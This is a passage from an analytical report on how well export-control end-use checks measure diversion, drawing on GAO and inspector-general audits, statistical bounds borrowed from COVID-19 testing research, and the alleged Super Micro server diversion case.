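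Suppose that 10,000 controlled shipments go to a country and that diverters take 500 of them, or 5 percent. Suppose also that 1,000 of the shipments look suspicious, including 200 of the diversions. Officials check only suspicious-looking shipments, so they find diversion in about 20 percent of their checks, a lift of 4. Diverters then learn which shipments officials check. The people behind 160 of those 200 diversions switch to established buyers and sensible shipping routes, and their shipments now look ordinary. That leaves 840 suspicious-looking shipments, of which 40 are diversions. Officials now find diversion in about 4.8 percent of their checks.

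Diverters still take 500 shipments, but the unfavorable rate has fallen by three-quarters and is now slightly below the true prevalence. An official who saw only the rate might think enforcement had worked.

In this example, the upper limit failed only once about 80 percent of the suspicious-looking diverters had disguised themselves. If only half had done so, officials would have found diversion in 11 percent of their checks, and the lift would still have been 2.2. Evasion must therefore be very widespread to reverse the effect of targeting, although a little is enough to make the unfavorable rate a misleading measure of change. Widespread evasion is plausible where diverters are professionals with a lot of money at stake, as in the smuggling of advanced chips.

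*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) includes a more abstract version of the problem. Each case has a score that is supposed to predict its outcome, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. An auditor reviews every case that scores above 0.5 and hardly any of the others. If the outcome equals the score, the true average is 0.5, but the average among the audited cases is close to 0.75. If the relationship is reversed, the audited average is too low by about the same amount. The auditor would need information about the low-scoring cases to tell which error occurred.

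### Checks follow the officers

Selection can also go wrong because officials can't easily reach the riskiest places. State and Commerce have identified 36 countries where firearms are at high risk of diversion or misuse. According to GAO, 26 of them were outside any Export Control Officer's area as of October 2024. Two-thirds of the 36 are in the Western Hemisphere or Africa, most of which no officer covered. Those two regions accounted for 42 percent of the firearms license applications Commerce approved in fiscal 2021 to 2023.

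Good targeting within one region doesn't make up for leaving another unchecked. Suppose two regions each receive 5,000 exports, and 2 percent are diverted in one and 10 percent in the other, for an overall rate of 6 percent. All the officers work in the safer region, and 4 percent of the exports they check turn out to be diversions. Their lift is 2 within that region but only 0.67 across both. The 4 percent rate is a valid upper limit on diversion in the region they cover, but it is too low for the two combined.

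BIS partly fills the gaps in Export Control Officer coverage with Sentinel teams and diplomatic staff. In fiscal 2021 to 2023, the officers carried out about 55 percent of its firearms checks, Sentinel teams 38 percent, and diplomatic staff the remaining 7 percent. Sentinel teams are an imperfect substitute because their trips generally take place only between May and September and depend on BIS having enough money. They also rarely do pre-license checks because they plan their trips weeks ahead.

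GAO's regional figures suggest that checks were not spread in proportion to licenses. Europe, the Western Hemisphere, and East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 88 percent of Commerce's approved firearms applications but only 77 percent of its checks. Africa, the Middle East and the rest of Asia therefore received about twice as many checks as their share of licenses would predict. In the three years before oversight of firearms exports moved from State to Commerce, Africa was among State's top three regions for checks but not for approved applications. Africa also had the highest unfavorable rate, at 40 percent, compared with 13 percent in the Western Hemisphere.

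That is some evidence of a lift above 1 between regions, although the unfavorable rates come from targeted checks. It is also too coarse to settle the question, because GAO did not publish the share of checks in the 36 high-risk countries, and Commerce could have checked many exports to Africa without visiting the riskiest countries there.

Analysts can reduce the problem by calculating a separate upper limit for each country or region and weighting each limit by the number of exports there. The second premise then only has to hold within each place. But where officials have checked nothing, the upper limit is 100 percent.

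### Three explanations for BIS's 20 percent

Almost 20 percent of BIS's Russia-related checks had non-favorable results. BIS took this as proof that specialists were detecting violations and companies whose legitimacy they could not establish.

Good targeting is one possible explanation for the non-favorable rate. If only 1 percent of comparable shipments would have had a non-favorable result when checked, specialists found such results at nearly 20 times the background rate, and BIS is right to be pleased.

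Another possibility is that bad results were common everywhere. After February 2022, Russian buyers had strong reasons to get American electronics through third countries. If one in five comparable shipments would also have come out non-favorable, the specialists selecting the checks did no better than chance. The 20 percent rate would then point to an alarming problem across the trade.

The 20 percent figure could also largely reflect poor access. Inspectors could not complete 94 of the 132 checks with non-favorable results. Some of those companies may have been fronts, but others may have been legitimate firms in places where inspectors couldn't get into a building. To the extent that access was the problem, the figure measures neither diversion nor targeting.

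The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General did not try to choose between these explanations. It replied that BIS's results and limited resources "underscore—rather than excuse" the lack of a systematic way to direct checks to the riskiest shipments. Elsewhere in the audit, it wrote that BIS has no real ability to measure how much the checks contribute to compliance.

The auditors are right that BIS hasn't shown that its targeting is effective, because a 20 percent unfavorable rate can't show that without a comparison group. But they haven't shown that the targeting was ineffective, since an undocumented method can still find violators. They also complain that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exports. Such low coverage makes it hard to draw conclusions about the unchecked exports, but it doesn't invalidate the 38 unfavorable results.

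BIS's case system held another 2,312 checks from the same two years that did not mainly concern Russia or Belarus. If a much smaller share of those were non-favorable, it would be less plausible that one check in five is non-favorable wherever BIS conducts them. But officials targeted those checks too, so the comparison would still not show how much targeting raises the non-favorable rate.

### A parallel from COVID-19 testing

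Epidemiologists had a similar problem in the spring of 2020. Health authorities tested few people for the coronavirus, mostly those with symptoms or close contact with a known case, and the infection rate among everyone else was unknown. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) worked out what the test results implied for the whole population. They started from the same identity, with tested people in place of checked exports.

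By April 6, Illinois had tested 0.5 percent of its population, and 19.5 percent of the tests had come back positive. Without any assumption about untested people, the lower and upper bounds on the infection rate were more than 99 percentage points apart. Manski and Molinari assumed that the infection rate was no higher among untested people than among tested ones, which they called testing monotonicity. The second premise of the upper-limit argument is the same assumption about exports.

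To allow for inaccurate tests, they assumed that positive results were always right but that between 10 and 40 percent of negative results were wrong. In the worst case, the infection rate among tested people was the 19.5 percent who tested positive plus 40 percent of the other 80.5 percent, or 51.7 percent. Under testing monotonicity, this was also the upper bound for Illinois as a whole. The lower bound was 0.1 percent. The bounds were 0.8 and 64.5 percent for New York, and 0.3 and 51 percent for Italy.

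The upper bound on the infection rate in Illinois was more than two and a half times the share of tests that were positive. Targeting alone did not make that share an upper limit on the infection rate, because tests could miss infections. Likewise, targeting alone does not make the unfavorable rate an upper limit on the diversion rate if inspectors miss diversions.

The identity and the no-assumption bounds apply unchanged to exports because they are only arithmetic. Testing monotonicity can also apply, but the case for it is weaker. Manski and Molinari defended it by citing the rules for getting a test, which commonly required symptoms or contact with a known case. BIS has selection rules too, but its auditors found that most specialists did not know or use them. Diverters also have a strong reason to look like ordinary customers, while a person with a fever in April 2020 usually had no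 reason to hide it from a doctor.

The assumptions about test accuracy don't carry over to end-use checks. Many unfavorable checks involve no diversion, so we can't treat every "positive" as correct. This undermines the lower bound, which was close to zero anyway, but doesn't affect the upper bound. The assumption that 10 to 40 percent of negatives were wrong was a judgment about nasal swabs, so it doesn't apply to warehouse visits.

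Manski and Molinari also used the fact that the share of people who have *ever* been infected can't fall over time. Nor can the share of a fixed batch of exports that has ever been diverted. This constraint would help if officials kept rechecking the same batch, but State's and Commerce's annual figures cover different exports each year.

Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, accepted Manski and Molinari's general approach but objected to how they handled test errors. If up to 40 percent of negative results may be wrong, the upper bound cannot fall below 40 percent, even if every test comes back negative. Stoye instead assumed that tests detect between 70 and 95 percent of infections among the people tested. For Illinois on March 16, this reduced the upper bound from 46 to 13 percent.

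Stoye also showed how to tighten the upper bound when there is reason to think that targeting is strong. He used a selectivity factor, κ (kappa), the odds that an infected person gets tested divided by the odds for an uninfected person. It plays much the same role as targeting lift. For Italy on April 6, the upper bound was 26 percent if κ was at least 1, 15 percent if it was at least 2, and 8 percent if it was at least 5.

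His formula also applies to exports. Suppose checks are error-free, cover a tiny share of exports and find diversion 20 percent of the time. If κ is at least 2, the overall prevalence is at most 11 percent, and if κ is at least 5, the limit is just under 5 percent. Stoye noted that κ could also be below 1, for instance when authorities target tests at the wrong population. A κ of 0.5 would put the prevalence of diversion at 33 percent. Anyone who claims that the unfavorable rate greatly overstates diversion is implicitly claiming a high κ, and can use the formula to calculate how high it must be.

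Sacks, Menachemi and colleagues (2022), in *What can we learn about SARS-CoV-2 prevalence from testing and hospital data?*, applied testing monotonicity to COVID-19 in Indiana, where they could compare their bounds with results from a random sample of residents that Menachemi and others had tested. They stressed that the assumption has to hold only on average. Some people may avoid a test because they fear the result, as long as they don't outweigh those who seek one because they feel ill. Under this assumption, between 0.05 and 4.5 percent of residents had an active infection in the week of June 12, 2020.

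Sacks and colleagues then lowered the upper bound to 2.2 percent by using patients hospitalized for other reasons, such as childbirth or a car accident. Hospitals tested many of these patients regardless of symptoms, and the researchers assumed these patients were at least as likely to be infected as the general population. The estimates from the random sample fell within the bounds.

The equivalent for exports would be checks that officials made for reasons unrelated to suspicion. If BIS made any, their results would be more informative about ordinary exports than the overall rate. Sacks and colleagues recommended reporting test results separately by the reason for the test, and BIS's case system has a field for the reason behind each check. But the 2020 audit found those recorded reasons unreliable, so BIS would probably have to review the documents for each check before publishing a reliable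 breakdown.

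## Diverted goods that pass a check

Some diverted exports can get a favorable rating even when officials check them. The upper-limit argument still holds as long as inspectors wrongly suspect at least as many honest recipients as they miss diverters. Whether they do is unknown, because nobody has measured how often inspectors make either error.

### Correcting a rate for errors

Sensitivity is the chance that a check rates a diverted shipment unfavorable. If inspectors visit 100 diverted shipments and rate 60 unfavorable, sensitivity is 60 percent. Specificity is the chance that a check does not rate a properly used shipment unfavorable. If inspectors visit 100 properly used shipments and rate three unfavorable, those three are false alarms and specificity is 97 percent.

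Every unfavorable result is either a diversion that inspectors caught or a false alarm. Writing r for the unfavorable rate, Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and p₁, as before, for the prevalence of diversion among checked exports:

r = p₁ × Se + (1 − p₁) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for the prevalence gives:

p₁ = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, diverted goods are no more likely than other goods to get an unfavorable rating, so the rating provides no evidence about whether goods were diverted.

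BIS rated 38 of its 676 Russia-related checks unfavorable, or 5.6 percent. If sensitivity was 0.5 and specificity 0.98, the corrected prevalence is (0.056 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.98 − 1), or about 7.5 percent, which means about 51 of the checks involved diverted goods. Inspectors would have missed half of those, about 25, and wrongly rated about 12 other checks unfavorable. Because the missed diversions outnumber the false alarms, the unfavorable rate would be too low to serve as an upper limit on diversion.

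If specificity was only 0.94, false alarms could explain the whole rate. Inspectors would have reported about 41 unfavorable results in 676 checks even if nobody had diverted anything, which is more than they did report. The formula gives a slightly negative prevalence, which in practice means zero.

The table below shows the corrected prevalence, in percent, for other combinations.

| Sensitivity | Specificity 100% | Specificity 98% | Specificity 97% | Specificity 95% |
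|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 11.2 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 28.1 | 20.1 | 15.4 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 56.2 | 45.3 | 37.4 | 12.4 |

With a sensitivity of 50 percent and a specificity of 97 percent, missed diversions and false alarms cancel out, so the unfavorable rate happens to equal the true diversion rate among the checks. The ratings alone are no reason to prefer that combination to any other in the table.

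The unfavorable rate, 5.6 percent, is a weighted average of the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate (1 − Sp), so it must lie between them. If diverted goods are more likely than others to fail a check, then sensitivity was at least 5.6 percent and specificity at least 94.4 percent, allowing for chance variation. These limits are compatible with any prevalence from 0 to 100 percent.

Measuring the sensitivity of end-use checks would require a set of goods known to have been diverted, along with the ratings inspectors gave them. Neither department has published such data. In the 2026 audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General selected 25 favorable checks and looked at whether the files contained appropriate documents, which can't establish whether the goods were still there.

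Both error rates also depend on how Commerce defines its ratings. An inspector may correctly rate a company unfavorable for breaking a rule that has nothing to do with diversion, but that counts as a false alarm in an estimate of diversion. A diverter who keeps the inspector out gets an unverified rating, which counts as a miss. Leaving out the 94 unverified checks raises the unfavorable rate to 6.5 percent and, with the same assumed error rates, the corrected prevalence to 9.4 percent. The 9.4 percent estimate covers only the checks that inspectors completed.

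The correction is even less stable for State, which rated 27 percent of its checks unfavorable in fiscal 2025. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the corrected prevalence is 8 percent if specificity is 0.75 and 23 percent if it is 0.80. State's broad definition of "unfavorable" makes a specificity in that range plausible, but nobody knows its value to within five percentage points.

The 7.5 percent is an estimate of p₁, which does not cover unchecked exports. Even an analyst who knew both error rates exactly would need an assumption about targeting to estimate the prevalence among all exports from p₁.

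### GAO's 2004 study

The most detailed public evidence on how checks can miss diversion dates from January 2004, when GAO published a study of Commerce's post-shipment verifications in 14 "countries of concern", including China, India, Israel and Russia. GAO chose them because each appeared on at least five of 12 US government lists of countries that might support terrorism or weapons proliferation. Commerce approved 7,680 licenses for these countries in fiscal 2000 to 2002 and completed verifications on 428 of them, or about 6 percent. GAO reviewed the trip reports and cables for all 428 and found that officials had rated 82 percent favorable.

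A favorable rating was supposed to mean that the item was at the location given on the license and was being used for its stated purpose. But agents gave 62 favorable ratings without seeing the item. In some cases it was at a different location. In others it was portable, or the company had used it up or built it into another product.

In January 2003, for example, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal imaging cameras to demonstrate to customers. All but one of the cameras were out in the field, so the agents couldn't inspect them or tell whether the company was obeying the license conditions. They talked to company officials and rated the check favorable.

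Eighty-two percent of 428 is about 351 checks. Treating the 62 as unverified leaves 289, which lowers the favorable share to about 68 percent.

The 62 shipments in the recount were not necessarily diverted. Nobody can inspect a chemical that a factory has already used, and most of these companies may have been honest. But an agent who doesn't see the goods can detect diversion only from signs in the paperwork or the conversation, so such checks must have low sensitivity. Diversion was probably also more common among the unseen items than among the rest, since diverted goods are often not where the license says they are.

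Agents also carried out 104 of the 428 checks at the importer's office instead of the end user's. One Indian company had imported thermal cameras and sold them to other Indian companies, and the agents visited only its headquarters. They had to rely on its account of what its customers were doing. Agents rated 57 of these 104 checks favorable.

GAO had good reason to criticize those 57 ratings, but agents also appear to have often been cautious. They rated 55 percent of the checks at importers' offices favorable, compared with about 91 percent of the other 324 checks. The importer checks produced roughly 60 percent of all non-favorable results. Agents may have been reluctant to vouch for end users they hadn't met, or resellers may have been riskier customers. If reluctance was the main reason, much of the non-favorable rate reflected how far along the supply chain agents got.

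GAO didn't say how many of the 57 were also among the 62. If none were, agents both reached the end user and saw the goods in only 232 of the favorable checks, or 54 percent of the total. If all 57 were, the figure stays at 68 percent.

The auditors found other weaknesses that made misuse hard to detect even when officials could see the goods. Nearly all licenses for countries of concern came with conditions. A license for chip-making equipment might limit how fine the circuits could be, and one for a chemical might allow its use only in medicines. But nine of the 25 companies the auditors visited or spoke with in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia reported that US officials had neither asked about license conditions nor tried to verify compliance. Only five had a copy of the conditions. Twenty-five companies are too few to estimate how often this happened, but officials who ignore the conditions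 during a check have almost no chance of finding a breach of them.

Agents who took part in end-use checks often lacked the knowledge to judge compliance. GAO surveyed 35 of them, and 26 replied. More than three-quarters of those who replied had received no training in electronics, telecommunications, information security, lasers and a few other fields that together made up 89 percent of the checks. About two-thirds found it easy to assess compliance for computers and machine tools, but about three-quarters did not find it easy for toxic chemicals, pathogens and information systems.

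In February 2003, a team of engineers from the Commerce and Defense departments spent a day learning about a type of semiconductor manufacturing tool and how to tell whether a company was using it as the license required. They then examined the exported equipment in China and concluded that the company had complied. Because of that preparation, their finding is stronger evidence of compliance than a favorable rating from an agent who has never seen such a machine.

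### Commerce's objection

Commerce generally agreed with GAO's recommendations but rejected the conclusion that its checks gave limited assurance. It said GAO had misunderstood their purpose. According to Commerce, a check could verify that an item had reached the stated user for the stated purpose at one point in time. It could not offer a "lifetime guarantee of compliance". Commerce also argued that the checks improved later licensing decisions. It had recently denied a license because an earlier check showed that the end user was diverting crime-control items to China.

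GAO replied that Commerce's own guidance from June 2000 called post-shipment verifications the first line of defense against illegal transfers after export. Commerce officials had told the auditors that they gave more weight in licensing to tips from industry and information from other agencies. GAO did not change its conclusions, although it changed "little assurance" in the draft's title to "limited" in the published version.

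Commerce was right that timing matters, because a check can't catch a diversion that happens after it. Suppose inspectors catch 80 percent of the diversions that have already happened when they arrive, but half of all diversions happen later. Their sensitivity to diversion at any time is then only 40 percent. An analyst who uses the Rogan–Gladen correction has to decide whether to estimate the share of goods already diverted at the time of the check or the share diverted at any time. In this example, the second estimate requires a sensitivity of 40 percent.

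The objection is a weaker defense of the 62 favorable ratings, because in those cases the agents hadn't seen the items even at that one point in time. Commerce conceded in a note to its response that the checks GAO used as examples should not have been rated favorable. Agents would have put them in a different category under a protocol Commerce had introduced in June 2003. The protocol also called for training before every trip, though GAO noted that only two agents had received that training by December 2003.

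GAO reported in 2006 that Commerce had carried out all three of the study's recommendations. Commerce revised its training, told agents to bring the license conditions on visits, and stopped counting a visit as successful unless the agent could check compliance with those conditions. It also required exporters to give end users the conditions in writing.

Sensitivity has therefore probably improved, and the 2004 numbers shouldn't be applied to recent checks. Today's unverified rating covers cases where the officer can't determine what happened to an item, so a visit like the one to the Russian camera importer should no longer count as favorable. It is hard to tell whether supervisors always follow that rule, because most of the files auditors reviewed for the 2026 report lacked supporting records.

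### What advance notice can hide

Commerce gives advance notice of its checks, and how much this helps a dishonest company depends on what it has to hide.

Advance notice of a check helps a company most when it still has the goods but misuses them. Suppose a factory imports a machine tool to make car parts but uses it to make missile parts. The machine is in the right building and its serial number matches the invoice, so only its use is wrong. An inspector who arrived unannounced might see it making missile parts, but a company that expects the visit will probably switch the machine to car parts beforehand.

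Missing goods are harder to hide. A company that has sold a shipment to a forbidden customer usually can't get it back for the check, however much notice it has. It can use the time to think of an excuse, forge a sales record or find something that looks like the missing goods. Notice is more useful if the company has only lent the goods to an affiliate across town and can ask for them back.

Some problems remain visible however much notice a company gets. With two weeks' notice, a buyer that exists only on paper will struggle to acquire a factory to show an inspector. A company also cannot change records held by the US exporter or a foreign customs service, so an inspector who already has those records can compare them with what the company presents.

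These differences affect which violations appear in the results. Suppose that 40 of 60 diversions involve missing goods and the other 20 involve misuse of goods that are still present. Inspectors who arrive unannounced catch 80 percent of the first group and half of the second, or 42 in all, for a sensitivity of 70 percent. If they give notice, they catch 60 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second. Sensitivity falls to 42 percent, and 24 of the 25 diversions they find involve missing goods. A reader might conclude that misuse was rare, even though it made up a third of all diversions.

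Advance notice also makes an honest company less likely to get a bad rating, because it has time to find its staff, equipment and records. In GAO's 2004 study, some checks were inconclusive because importers hadn't responded to a request to meet while the agents were in the country. In another case, agents in India couldn't inspect all of a shipment because a computer had gone to the company's office in a different city. Surprise visits would probably raise sensitivity, but they could also produce more false alarms and unfinished checks.

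Commerce can't always choose how to arrange a visit. According to the 2004 study, China required it to follow set procedures, while Hong Kong did not ask to be told about visits. Even where the host government doesn't need to be told, inspectors often need someone to let them into the building.

### Diverters with money

No one has measured how the sensitivity of end-use checks varies with a diverter's resources, but it is probably lowest for diverters with the most money. Someone who illegally resells a single camera has an empty shelf and perhaps an unconvincing explanation, while a well-funded group can maintain a real office with employees, keep convincing records and put another item in place of the diverted one.

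A group that diverts valuable goods also has more reason to pay for a deception. Suppose a deception costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of failing a check from 80 to 30 percent. It is worth the cost if failing would lose the diverter more than $400,000. Someone who has diverted a $20,000 camera would do better to risk the check without it, while a group that has diverted $100 million of electronics would readily pay.

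Advance notice makes the deception far cheaper. Without notice, the group would have to prepare every shipment for a check that probably won't come. If officials check one shipment in 100 and preparation costs the same per shipment, preparing is worthwhile only if failing a check would cost the group more than $40 million. With notice, the group can wait until officials announce a visit, and the threshold returns to $400,000.

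An average sensitivity can hide this problem. Suppose there are 50 diversions, 45 worth $100,000 each and five worth $100 million each. Inspectors catch 55 percent of the small ones and 10 percent of the large ones. On average they catch about half of the diversions, so a sensitivity of 0.5 is accurate for the share of shipments, but they catch only about a tenth of the diverted value.

Large schemes, however, involve more people who might talk and more payments that a bank might question. Officials can also send specialists to inspect valuable equipment, as they did with the semiconductor tools in China. The authorities may therefore catch large diverters fairly often by other means, but that would not make a favorable end-use check on one any more reliable.

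### The Super Micro case

Prosecutors have described this kind of expensive deception in the $2.5 billion server case mentioned earlier. The three defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The following account is the prosecutors' and has not been tested at trial.

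According to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. The servers contained advanced chips that require a license to export to China. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and others sent large numbers of the servers there anyway, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

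The manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to confirm that the buyer still had the servers. Prosecutors say the defendants deceived them with thousands of non-working replicas, some of which were in a rented warehouse for a company audit in August 2025. Prosecutors also say that Sun and a broker later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, describes that inspection as a post-shipment verification in December 2025.

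The replicas may not have been the main weakness in the company's own audits. The same summary describes allegations that Liaw and Chang worked to remove holds that compliance staff had placed on shipments, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* reports that one auditor was allegedly away being entertained at the buyer's expense and received photos and videos of the replicas instead of inspecting them. Like the agents who never saw the Russian company's cameras, an auditor who stays away does not see the goods in person, so a replica need not be perfect to fool him.

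AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, when the real servers were already in China. Prosecutors call the replicas an attempt to pass the inspection, but neither their announcement nor the article gives the officer's conclusion.

The case therefore can't be counted as a diversion that a government check missed. The officer may have accepted the replicas, seen through them, or left the check unverified. Investigators may also have suspected the buyer before the visit, since a grand jury returned an indictment only about three months later, in March 2026, and BIS cases generally take four to five years to investigate and close. If the visit was part of an existing investigation, it would be weak evidence of how routine checks perform.

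The allegations suggest that seeing the goods may not be enough. Lowering the favorable share in the 2004 study from 82 to 68 percent removes only the checks in which no agent saw the item, but an inspector shown a convincing replica would also report having seen the item. Commerce's 2003 protocol was meant to address this by training agents to confirm that the items they saw were the ones exported. A favorable rating is stronger evidence when the file records how the inspector confirmed the match.

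A clean result for some transactions can be weak evidence about others. In 2024, a Super Micro board member led an investigation that covered 11 export transactions identified by the company's former auditor. She found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*. Prosecutors date the alleged scheme to around October 2023, so it may already have been going on during the investigation. Her finding could still have been correct for all 11 transactions if none involved the Southeast Asian buyer.

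Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court when Sun entered his plea. Super Micro is not a defendant and has said that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Sun's plea doesn't prove the charges against the other two men.

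Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). If the Commerce officer testifies, the public may learn how the December check was rated and why.

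## Refused, restricted and unfinished checks

A diverter who can keep inspectors out doesn't need replica servers to fool them. When officials can't complete a check, they don't learn whether the goods were there, and the unfavorable rate depends on how the agency counts that check.

An end-use check can fail to produce a result in four main ways: the foreign party refuses the visit, its government blocks or rations visits, inspectors can't find the party, or the agency never carries out the check. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) lists the second and third among the agency's reasons for incomplete checks. Checks in which the recipient can't account for the goods are also unverified, although goods missing without explanation are closer to evidence of diversion than to a lack of evidence.

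What a missing result suggests about a company depends on why it is missing. If inspectors find no company at the address on the export papers, the buyer may be a front. A government's refusal to allow a check is harder to interpret. If the government turns down every request, its refusals don't help distinguish companies that divert goods from those that don't. If BIS never sends anyone, the missing result doesn't reflect anything the company did.

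### Bounds on the Russia-related checks

Suppose for now that completed checks are always right, so that "unfavorable" means diverted and "favorable" means not diverted. Of BIS's 676 Russia-related checks, 38 were unfavorable, 544 favorable and 94 unverified. If q is the share of the 94 unverified checks that involved diversion, the prevalence of diversion among all 676 is:

p₁ = (38 + 94q) / 676

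The prevalence is 5.6 percent if every unverified case was clean (q = 0) and 19.5 percent if every one was a diversion (q = 1). If diversion was as common among unverified cases as among completed ones (q = 38/582), the prevalence is 6.5 percent. The bounds are 13.9 percentage points apart, which is the unverified share of all checks. Checking more shipments would not narrow that gap unless inspectors completed a larger share of the checks.

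The 94 cases were probably not all clean. BIS had picked these transactions because it suspected a link to Russia, and at least one buyer, the Hong Kong company with no premises there, looked like a front. But q could still be low. In October 2022 BIS removed nine Chinese parties from the Unverified List, including the drug manufacturer Wuxi Biologics, because it had verified them. It later removed 27 more parties for the same reason, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. These 36 are not a fair sample, because a party that can pass a check has more reason to seek one. Verifying a company also doesn't prove that it still has every item it received.

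The opposite assumption, that all 94 were diversions, rules out innocent refusals. Besides wanting to protect trade secrets, a company may fear trouble with its own government if it admits American officials. It may have moved, closed, or passed the request to someone who ignored it. A company that bought the goods through a distributor may also see no reason for a foreign government to inspect its factory.

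The middle assumption is reasonable when the obstacle has nothing to do with the company, such as a canceled trip. It is weaker when a government blocks visits, since it may be most protective of sites with military ties. It is weakest when companies decide for themselves, because diverters have more to gain by refusing than other companies do. Refusing a check is also safer for diverters than failing one, since an unverified check doesn't have to result in an investigative lead and seldom puts a company on the Unverified List. Specialists told the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General that they should have nominated parties to that list after 19 of the unverified checks but hadn't.

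An odds ratio, k, measures the strength of this effect. It is the odds that a check on a diverter ends up unverified, divided by the same odds for an honest party. The odds of diversion are 38 to 544 among the completed checks and k times that among the unverified ones.

| k | Diverters among the 94 unverified cases | Prevalence among all 676 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 7.3% |
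| 5 | 25.9% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 41.1% | 11.3% |

Even if k is 10, the prevalence is well below the upper bound. For half of the unverified parties to be diverters, k would have to be about 14. Nobody has measured k, but values between 1 and 10 seem more plausible than either extreme, and they would put the prevalence between about 6 and 11 percent. That range assumes the completed checks were right, and it doesn't cover exports that BIS never selected.

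BIS could narrow the range by publishing why each check failed. Suppose diverters made up 6.5 percent of parties whose governments blocked the check, 25 percent of parties that refused it and 60 percent of parties that inspectors couldn't find. If the 94 cases consisted of 70 blocked checks, 15 refusals and nine missing companies, 7.6 percent of the 676 would be diverters. With 20 blocked checks, 30 refusals and 44 missing companies, the figure would be 10.8 percent. The auditors reviewed all 94 files but did not publish this breakdown.

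The missing results also make it hard to compare years. The bounds on diversion among the checked shipments were 1.1 to 17.8 percent in fiscal 2022 and 7.2 to 20.1 percent in fiscal 2023. Because the ranges overlap, diversion could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

State counts companies that refuse checks as failures in its headline rate. Refusal was a factor in 55 of its unfavorable cases in 2025. Commerce calculates its 5.6 percent rate as if companies that refused had passed.

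### Access to China from 1998 to 2006

Many of the missing results are for exports to China. The country had resisted post-shipment verifications on grounds of sovereignty since the early 1980s, according to *High Performance Computers*, part of the House Select Committee's inquiry into China's acquisition of American technology. In November 1997, Congress made the problem measurable by requiring Commerce to verify every computer above a certain speed exported to 50 countries of military or proliferation concern. Because Commerce could no longer choose only suspicious shipments, targeting was not supposed to affect the results.

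Over the following year, US companies exported 390 of these computers, and Commerce completed checks on 104. GAO reported in 1999 that all 104 checks were favorable. But 191 of the 390 computers went to China, and Commerce completed a check on only one of them. The other 103 checks covered about half of the computers sent elsewhere.

A perfect record on 104 computers is some evidence about the countries that let inspectors in, but for China the results are consistent with any prevalence of diversion from zero to 99.5 percent. Commerce had also found that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user, in apparent violation of US rules. That case didn't count against the 104 because Commerce was still investigating and hadn't completed the verification.

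The June 1998 arrangement between China and the United States on end-use visits did not cover 187 of the 190 unchecked computers in China. Of those 187, 105 had shipped before it took effect and 82 shipped later without a Chinese end-user certificate. Inspectors needed the certificate to arrange a visit, but US rules did not yet require exporters to obtain one. Requests to check the other three computers were pending. Commerce told GAO that trying to visit the 187 would be futile.

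The arrangement was restrictive even for the computers it covered. According to the House Select Committee, China regarded American requests as non-binding and insisted that one of its own ministries carry out each check. US commercial staff could attend only if China invited them. China also ruled out any check more than six months after a computer arrived, so a diverter could wait until checks were no longer allowed. The committee called the agreement useless, but could not publish its full terms because the Clinton administration said China would object.

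Access seems to have improved in practice. US officials had completed 100 checks under the arrangement by October 2000, mostly on high-performance computers, according to USINFO (2000), a State Department news service. That is an average of three or four a month, compared with one in all during the first few months. USINFO described American representatives visiting the companies themselves. But the number of completed checks doesn't show how many requests China turned down.

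Commerce officials told GAO for its January 2004 study, however, that China still limited the number of checks each year. Other governments were more open. Russia didn't require notice, although some of its government bodies wanted advance clearance. India had kept inspectors out of some facilities, but in May 2003 it opened every site they asked to see. Hong Kong let inspectors check whatever items they wanted.

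Commerce's new priorities for checks included Hong Kong, Russia, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. They didn't include China, although it had received 2,644 export licenses in three years, more than any of the other 13 countries of concern in the study. Commerce was negotiating for more visits to China, but in the meantime inspectors could probably complete more checks elsewhere in the same time.

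The negotiations led to the End-Use Visit Understanding of April 2004. An official summary, *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), described it as resolving a "long-standing issue" by setting procedures for visits and a way to discuss disputes. Six months later, Commerce Under Secretary Kenneth Juster said teams were making their scheduled visits without "any resistance" and had found no diversions, according to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004).

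Juster's statement is good evidence that relations had improved, but weak evidence about diversion. He was describing visits on a schedule both governments had agreed on, and the article doesn't give the number of visits or explain how officials chose the sites. The dispute wasn't entirely over, because in April 2006 the two governments were still calling for "full implementation" of the understanding, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006).

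### What rationed visits leave out

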